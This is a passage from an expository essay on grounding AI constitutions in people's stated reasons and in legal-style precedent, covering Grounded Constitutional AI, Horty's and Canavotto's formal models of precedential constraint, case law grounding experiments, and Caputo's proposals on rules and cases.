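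### Asking for reasons as well

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) tries to narrow down the values behind people's choices by using what they say about them. In one example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one response, the chatbot says it doesn't speak whatever language that is and asks the user to rephrase the problem in English. In the other, which is longer, it politely asks what the two words mean. A judge preferred the longer response, writing that the shorter one seemed "a little snarky" and that asking for English was dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that the judge values detail.

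Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, has a language model turn such written reasons into candidate principles. It then groups similar candidates, summarises the most central ones in each group, and scores the summaries by how well they predict people's choices. This supplies half of the constitution, and the other half comes from general statements about how AI should behave, which people wrote for the PRISM survey before talking to any chatbot. The researchers added these statements because ordinary conversations rarely raise serious moral questions. Words related to fairness appeared in only 0.7% of the written reasons for choices, compared with 11.5% of the survey statements. So a constitution based only on choices between chatbot responses would probably contain little about justice.

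The researchers showed 51 people a ten-principle constitution made this way and one made by Inverse Constitutional AI. Forty preferred the new one for governing AI in the United States, and ten preferred the other. When asked which one a community with diverse values could reasonably accept, 25 favoured the new one and 10 the other, with 16 ties.

The new constitution differed from the old one by using both people's reasons and their general statements about AI, so the result is weaker evidence for using reasons than it looks. Participants who explained their preference often mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and every response that did so favoured the new constitution. The survey statements were meant to supply these themes, so the statements alone might account for much of the preference for the new constitution.

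When another 50 people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time, without seeing the full lists, the new constitution's advantage disappeared. The clearest difference was on fairness, where the older method's principles scored slightly higher (4.33 out of 5, against 4.08). Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole and not just by adding up its parts. If so, asking judges to approve principles individually may not show whether they would accept the complete set.

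The choice of constitution also affected behaviour. The researchers trained one copy of a small language model on each constitution and gave both copies 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Harmful or violent suggestions appeared in 11% of the responses from the copy trained on the new constitution and 37% of those from the other. The two copies performed almost identically on standard tests of knowledge and social bias.

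Written reasons would help with Ruth and Omar up to a point. From their reasons for the first Saturday's split, the program could produce two principles, one about work and one about need. Both predict the verdict perfectly, and both could enter the constitution. Neither friend's view would disappear, as one of them does when the programmer's typing order decides the matter. But the constitution would then contain two principles that conflict on the second Saturday, and nothing in the method determines which should prevail. (Case law grounding, which refers to past decisions when judging new cases, avoids the need to write a principle at all.)

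Bell and colleagues describe their constitutions as only candidates. The people whose reasons went into them have never seen the resulting principles, and a high score does not mean that they approve of them. The researchers therefore want the people affected to discuss and ratify a constitution before any developer uses it, but do not provide a procedure for this. If ratification had to be unanimous, Ruth would reject the principle about need and Omar would reject the one about work, so they would still agree on the verdict but have no principle to accompany it.

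## Deciding new cases by precedent

Judges often agree on a verdict without agreeing on a principle that justifies it. The verdict can still become a *precedent*, a decided case that judges use to decide later ones. Which later cases a precedent governs depends on whether the judges also agreed on a reason for the outcome. Logicians have worked out how much difference this makes, and several research groups have designed AI systems that work from decided cases as well as, or instead of, written principles.

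### What a precedent binds

Computer scientists have modelled precedent since the 1980s. HYPO, an early program for American trade secrets law, generated the arguments that good lawyers might make for each side but did not pick a winner. In 2011 the philosopher John Horty asked instead when earlier decisions leave a later court no choice. *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* (Prakken, 2021) gives exact definitions of Horty's two models. Both models describe a case by its *factors*, which are features that each favour one side.

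Suppose a court that hears claims for compensation recognises four factors. Two favour the claimant: she suffered harm (*f*₁), and she relied on a promise (*f*₂). Two count against her: she took a known risk (*g*₁), and the other party is poor (*g*₂). Nadia stored her furniture in a neighbour's cellar. She knew it sometimes flooded, but the neighbour promised to mend the pump. He didn't, and a flood ruined all of it. Her case contains *f*₁, *f*₂ and *g*₁, and the court orders the neighbour to pay.

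In Horty's *reason model*, the court also states a reason, a set of favourable factors that it considers enough to outweigh everything on the other side. If the court says that the neighbour must pay because Nadia suffered harm, it ranks *f*₁ above *g*₁, and later courts must not contradict that ranking.

Tomas also loses his furniture in a cellar that he knew might flood, but nobody promised him anything, so his case contains only *f*₁ and *g*₁. The court must grant his claim, because to refuse it the court would have to cite the known risk, which would rank *g*₁ above *f*₁ and contradict Nadia's case. Ingrid's case is the same as Tomas's except that her neighbour is poor, which adds *g*₂. No court has yet compared harm with poverty, so this one may refuse her, which lawyers call *distinguishing* the precedent. It would have to cite the neighbour's poverty, because a refusal based on the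 known risk alone would again contradict Nadia's case.

The court's decision about Ingrid also becomes a precedent. If the court refuses her because of the neighbour's poverty alone, poverty now outranks harm, and a later claimant with only *f*₁ and *g*₂ must lose. If it cites the poverty and the known risk together, that later case could still go either way. Judges can therefore control how much a decision settles by how they word their reasons.

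### When the court records only the verdict

Suppose the judges agreed that Nadia should win but disagreed about why, so the court recorded no reason. Under Horty's *result model*, which covers this situation, the precedent binds a later court only if the new claim is at least as strong as Nadia's, meaning that it has every favourable factor hers had and no opposing factor hers lacked. Tomas had no promise to rely on, so the court may refuse him. It may refuse Ingrid for the same reason, and also because her neighbour is poor.

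The table shows what a later court must do if the judges in Nadia's case relied on the harm, if they relied on the promise, or if they gave only a verdict.

| Factors in the new claim | Reason: harm | Reason: promise | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁, *f*₂ | Must grant | Must grant | Must grant |
| *f*₁, *g*₁ (Tomas) | Must grant | May refuse | May refuse |
| *f*₂, *g*₁ | May refuse | Must grant | May refuse |
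| *f*₁, *g*₁, *g*₂ (Ingrid) | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |

A verdict without its reason binds a later court in exactly those cases where the court would be bound whichever reason the judges had. This is desirable in an incompletely theorized agreement, because it commits each judge only to what follows from that judge's own view. A learner is similarly cautious if it keeps every rule that fits the agreed cases and answers only when all those rules give the same answer.

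That caution reduces the number of combinations of factors that a precedent settles. Four factors can occur in 16 combinations. Nadia's case settles four of them if the reason is harm, four if it is the promise, and two if there is only a verdict. In general, each favourable factor that a court leaves out of its reason doubles the number of combinations the precedent settles. If a claimant had ten factors in her favour and the court relied on one, the precedent would settle only 1/512 as many combinations without that reason.

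The court could also record both reasons, and Prakken mentions a version of the model that allows this. Nadia's case would then settle six combinations, and the court would have to decide for Tomas. But a judge who relied on the promise never agreed that harm alone outweighs a known risk, and might well have decided against Tomas. If judges don't adopt each other's reasons, their agreement settles fewer later cases.

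### What the models take for granted

Both models assume that everyone agrees on the list of factors and on which side each one favours. Dancy would object that a factor can change sides, as borrowing a book does when the lender turns out to have stolen it. Ruth and Omar's disagreement poses a more basic difficulty, because each denies that the other's factor belongs on the list.

Even with an agreed list of factors, a court has to decide how to treat a factor that is missing from a case. If the absence of a promise counts against compensation, Tomas's case contains an opposing factor that Nadia's did not, and the court may refuse him compensation even if harm was the reason for the decision in her case. According to Prakken, Horty suggested deciding this separately for each factor.

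Many features also come in degrees. For example, Nadia's risk might have been slight and Tomas's grave. Prakken observes that it is often hard to specify whether a particular amount of a feature counts for or against the outcome, and he proposes a model that requires specifying only which direction of change helps which side. Judges can agree that a graver risk weakens a claim even if they disagree about the point at which a risk becomes too grave.

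A more serious limitation is that easy cases, in which every factor favours the same side, settle almost nothing in Horty's models, and these are probably the cases on which people with rival principles agree most often. A precedent ranks its reason only above the opposing factors that were present. On the first Saturday at the market, Mina had both the longer hours and the larger household, so nothing on the list favoured giving Paul the larger share. Even if Ruth had written down that hours were her reason, hours would not have outranked anything, and the second Saturday, when Paul worked longer, would still be undecided.

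### Precedents that contradict each other

Real courts sometimes overlook earlier decisions. Suppose a judge who has never heard of Nadia's case refuses Tomas because he took a known risk. Harm now ranks above risk in one decision and below it in the other. Under the reason model, as Horty first defined it, courts must keep the records consistent, which is impossible once the records contain a contradiction.

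Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, develops Horty's suggestion that courts whose precedents already conflict should add no *new* contradictions. She proves that this rule always permits at least one decision, so a court is never required both to grant a claim and to refuse it.

To apply the rule, a court looks for two kinds of earlier case. A *defeater* of a proposed decision is a case that went the other way, for a reason also present in the new case, even though the factors now cited were present then too. A *supporter* is a case that went the same way, for a reason included in the one now cited, against opposition at least as strong. The court may not make a decision that has a defeater and no supporter. With Nadia's win and Tomas's defeat both on record, the rule gives these results.

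- A claimant exactly like Nadia must win. Her case supports a grant, while Tomas's doesn't support a refusal, because he had no promise in his favour.
- A claimant exactly like Tomas may win or lose. Nadia's case supports a grant and his own supports a refusal.
- Ingrid must lose. Tomas's case defeats a grant, and Nadia's doesn't support one, because her neighbour wasn't poor.

The strongest claim succeeds, the weakest fails, and the one in between is open, which is a sensible outcome for records that contradict each other. But the court was free to compensate Ingrid before the judge's mistake and no longer is, even though nobody has ever decided that poverty matters more than harm.

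The rule is also practical to apply. A system with 20 factors on each side has 2⁴⁰ possible pairs of opposing reasons, more than a trillion, which is too many to check. Canavotto shows that a court only needs to compare the new reason with those in the record and check for supporters. With 100 earlier decisions on each side, that takes at most 300 comparisons.

Sometimes both decisions are permissible even though each contradicts some precedent. Canavotto suggests preferring the one with fewer defeaters, provided that it has at least as many supporters. That seems reasonable if the contradictions come from mistakes, but if they come from rival views of justice, this rule will tend to favour the view that produced more of the recorded cases.

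This matters more outside the law. *Towards a generalized Reason Model* (Thölke, 2024) describes a proposal by Canavotto and Horty to use the reason model in a child-care robot and in choosing between patients who need a donor organ. A system would collect people's decisions by watching them or reading documents, then reason from these decisions as a court does. People could read and check individual cases, and nobody would have to write all the rules by hand. But Thölke points out that parents from different families are very unlikely to agree consistently about every situation. A robot that preferred the decision with fewer defeaters might raise one family's children by other families' standards.

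Thölke also criticises the original model for allowing only two outcomes. It can't distinguish a claim that barely succeeds from an overwhelming one, so it can't choose the least bad of several bad options. It couldn't divide 12 jars of honey either, unless someone first turned the division into a series of yes-or-no questions.

### Principles with their past applications attached

Bruce McLaren had already used precedent in a computer model of ethics. His *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003) starts from the published opinions of an ethics board for American engineers. These opinions apply the broad principles in the engineers' code, such as putting public safety first, to the facts of particular cases. McLaren defined each principle by these applications because he thought no general definition could connect it reliably to new facts. His program, SIROCCO, takes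 a description of a new case and suggests which principles and past cases are relevant, but a person decides the verdict.

Precedent is most useful to people who share a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Ruth and Hana both want to divide by hours worked, and a record of earlier divisions might show whether a drive to the wholesaler had counted as work before. The record would help Ruth and Omar less, because they would attach different principles to the same cases.

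Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed building a stock of precedents for chatbots. They began with 33 "seed" questions about legal problems, many from a Reddit legal advice forum. One came from the owner of a mobile game company who sells users' data and wants to know what legal strategy to adopt. In August 2023, the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, including two law students. The experts considered five kinds of reply, from a warning that the question breaks the chatbot's rules to a detailed answer citing particular laws, and discussed which were appropriate and what that depended on. For the game company, the appropriate reply depended on factors such as whether children played the games and what information the company collected.

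A language model then wrote new cases by varying one of these details at a time. In one version the game company's advertisers collect no data, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they share data with the company. The researchers planned to have members of the public rate each reply for appropriateness and possible harm, and to correct any variants that made no sense.

Changing a single detail is a good way to find out whether it matters, as in the market stall example, where the hours were reversed. However, the planned ratings record how suitable or harmful people find a reply, but not why. The experts' discussions show which details lawyers consider important, though members of the public might care about others.

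### Precedents against written guidelines

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested whether precedents work better than rules. In their method, a program finds the 15 past cases whose wording is most similar to that of the new case. A person or a language model then marks which of these are relevant enough to count as precedents. The verdict is the most common decision among the marked cases or, in a tie, the decision in the most similar case. For comparison, other participants and the same language model judged the new cases using written guidelines.

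The researchers tried this with five groups, totaling 95 people. Three were Reddit communities, whose members decided whether moderators should keep or remove a comment. The other two groups rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. People in both had often seen toxic posts online, but only those in one group had been targets of such posts.

Precedents did significantly better than guidelines in four of the five groups. Accuracy in these groups rose by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people selected the precedents, and by 20.8 to 32.9 points when the language model did. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The differences there were 3.3 and 10.6 points, which were not statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators' tolerance of doubtful comments may have blurred the difference between the methods.

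Much of the benefit depended on making the precedents binding. After marking the relevant cases, participants also gave their own verdict, which could differ from the one the precedents implied. In the four successful groups, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. So people seem to have been better at recognising relevant cases than at predicting what their group would decide. The reverse seems true in r/AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines.

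Precedents are "binding" in a weaker sense here than in Horty's models, because a participant can avoid an unwelcome precedent by marking it irrelevant, without naming a factor that distinguishes the new case. The experiments were also small. The human test for r/Coronavirus, which showed the largest gain from people's use of precedents, used a single batch of ten comments.

The more important limit for learning about justice is how the researchers defined a correct answer. For each Reddit community, it was what the moderators had done, and for each group of raters, it was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. Every group worked from its own precedents and was scored against its own standard. The experiment therefore shows that past decisions can convey a community's standard better than its written rules do. It doesn't test whether people with rival principles would accept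 verdicts drawn from a common set of precedents, and averaging the ratings hides any such disagreement within a group.

### An agent that learns from a judge's reasons

A learner might do better to ask for a reason with each verdict, if a verdict alone settles so little. Dargasz (2025) built a simulated agent that does this in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent learns by trial and error to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the river if the agent bumps into them, and others sometimes fall in by themselves and drown unless it pulls them out.

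The agent starts with no moral rules. When it does something wrong, a "moral judge" tells it which duty it neglected and which fact created that duty. For example, if the agent carries on with a delivery while somebody is drowning, the judge tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because there was a person in the water. The agent then adds the rule "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and ranks it above the rules it was following.

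Dargasz took the form of these rules from Horty's work on defaults, such as the rule that birds fly. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) uses the same logic to make artificial agents respond to moral reasons. Each rule derives a duty from a fact. When two duties conflict, the higher-ranked rule defeats the other. If neither ranks higher, the agent picks one at random, and the judge may object. Once the agent settles on a duty to rescue someone, a separately trained network steers it towards the person in the water. If its only duty is to avoid pushing people, a filter blocks dangerous moves and the agent continues its delivery.

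This method needs fewer judgements than collecting verdicts alone, because one correction supplies a rule that the agent can use wherever the same fact occurs. But it also generalises more broadly than a court following the reason model. After Nadia's case, a later court could still decide differently if a new opposing factor appeared. Dargasz's agent stores a fixed ranking of its rules. If it has learned to put a rescue before the safety of one person on the bridge, it will do the same when there are five, because its rule depends only on whether anybody is there. The judge would have to notice the difference and correct the agent again, giving a reason that refers to the number of people.

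Dargasz argues that this approach doesn't tie the agent to a single moral theory or require access to the true one. That is correct, but the agent depends on the judge. In the experiments, the judge was a program with fixed rules, so its judgements never conflicted. Dargasz proposes that a group of people could replace it. If one of them taught the agent to put rescue first and another later taught it the opposite, the agent would have two contradictory rankings, because its learning procedure adds new rankings without removing old ones. Taken literally, the definitions would then make each rule defeat the other, so the agent would recognise neither duty and keep delivering its package.

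### Rules and cases together

The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2024) thinks AI developers should use rules and cases to specify each other. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, he borrows H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, an ambulance on its way to a heart attack, or an army truck that the town wants to display as a memorial. Adding definitions doesn't remove the uncertainty, because each definition also has to be interpreted. Hart thought officials must use their discretion in unclear cases, and Caputo emphasises that each decision then helps to fix what the rule means for the next one.

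A principle such as "be fair" is much vaguer than a rule about vehicles. Caputo observes that developers who train a model on written principles leave the model to interpret them using what it has already learned. Asking the public to choose the principles doesn't solve this, because people may agree on a pleasant phrase but mean different things by it. He proposes that when someone chooses a principle, a language model should generate examples of how the principle might apply, and the person should mark the ones that match what they meant. Researchers could then look for people who chose different principles but gave the same verdicts.

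This would show what Ruth and Omar have in common as well as what divides them. It wouldn't decide the second Saturday, and Caputo accepts that a model would still have difficulty with disputes that are really about higher values. He also says that someone would have to choose which decisions count as precedents and how much weight each has. The proposal still needs testing.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a judge's precedents to a model's training data, since both constrain later decisions. When several rules fit the precedents equally well, a judge chooses between them by considering things like justice and good policy. Human judges can do this because they already have views about justice. A system that is supposed to learn its view of justice from the cases can draw only on whatever it picked up from earlier training.

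Large developers already combine principles with examples. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, follows many of its rules with short sample conversations that show a good reply and a bad one. Anthropic relies less on rules in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It includes a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains its reasons and asks the model to use judgement. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the whole document most coherent, given the company's explanations and its views about particular cases, much as Dworkin expected Hercules to interpret the law.

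In both documents, the company supplies the principles and the examples that illustrate them. The examples don't bind the model as precedents would. They can show what the company means by fairness, but not what people with different ideas of fairness have agreed on.

### Choosing, comparing and correcting precedents

Whoever selects the cases strongly influences what a system learns from them. In Horty's models, a court can rank two factors only after a case arises in which they conflict. If a collector never includes a poor defendant, poverty stays unranked, and no verdict in the collection will look wrong. Courts hear whatever disputes litigants bring, whereas an AI developer can choose the cases. Leaving the choice to a language model isn't neutral either. Caputo worries that models will generate cases close to the most typical meaning of a word, when the hard cases involve borderline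 uses.

Somebody also has to decide what makes two cases similar, as casuists and lawyers have always had to do. Chen and Zhang measure similarity by comparing the texts of the cases. Descriptions of the two Saturdays at the market would differ only in who worked eight hours and who worked four, so their program would probably treat one as an excellent guide to the other, as Omar does. A list of factors makes the standard explicit, so Ruth could at least see what she was objecting to. But people must agree on the list before any precedent can bind them.

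Early decisions can have lasting effects even if every later court follows the rules. Two towns might both begin with Nadia's case, decided because of the harm she suffered. In the first town, the judge who hears Ingrid's claim refuses it because her neighbour is poor. In the second, the judge grants it because she suffered harm. The next claimant suffered harm, took no risk and has a poor neighbour. The first town must refuse him and the second must pay him. Both courts have applied precedent correctly, but the result depends on which judge happened to hear Ingrid's case.

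Courts can overrule a precedent they come to regard as wrong. Caputo cites a recent United States Supreme Court statement that following precedent is a norm but "not an inexorable command". An AI system could have a similar power, but Chen and Zhang treat every past judgement as a reliable source of truth. To overrule the decision about Ingrid, someone would need a reason to think it mistaken. The earlier precedent can't provide one, because it permitted either result. The reason would have to come from a principle about harm and poverty, or from people who looked at her case again and agreed that she should have won.
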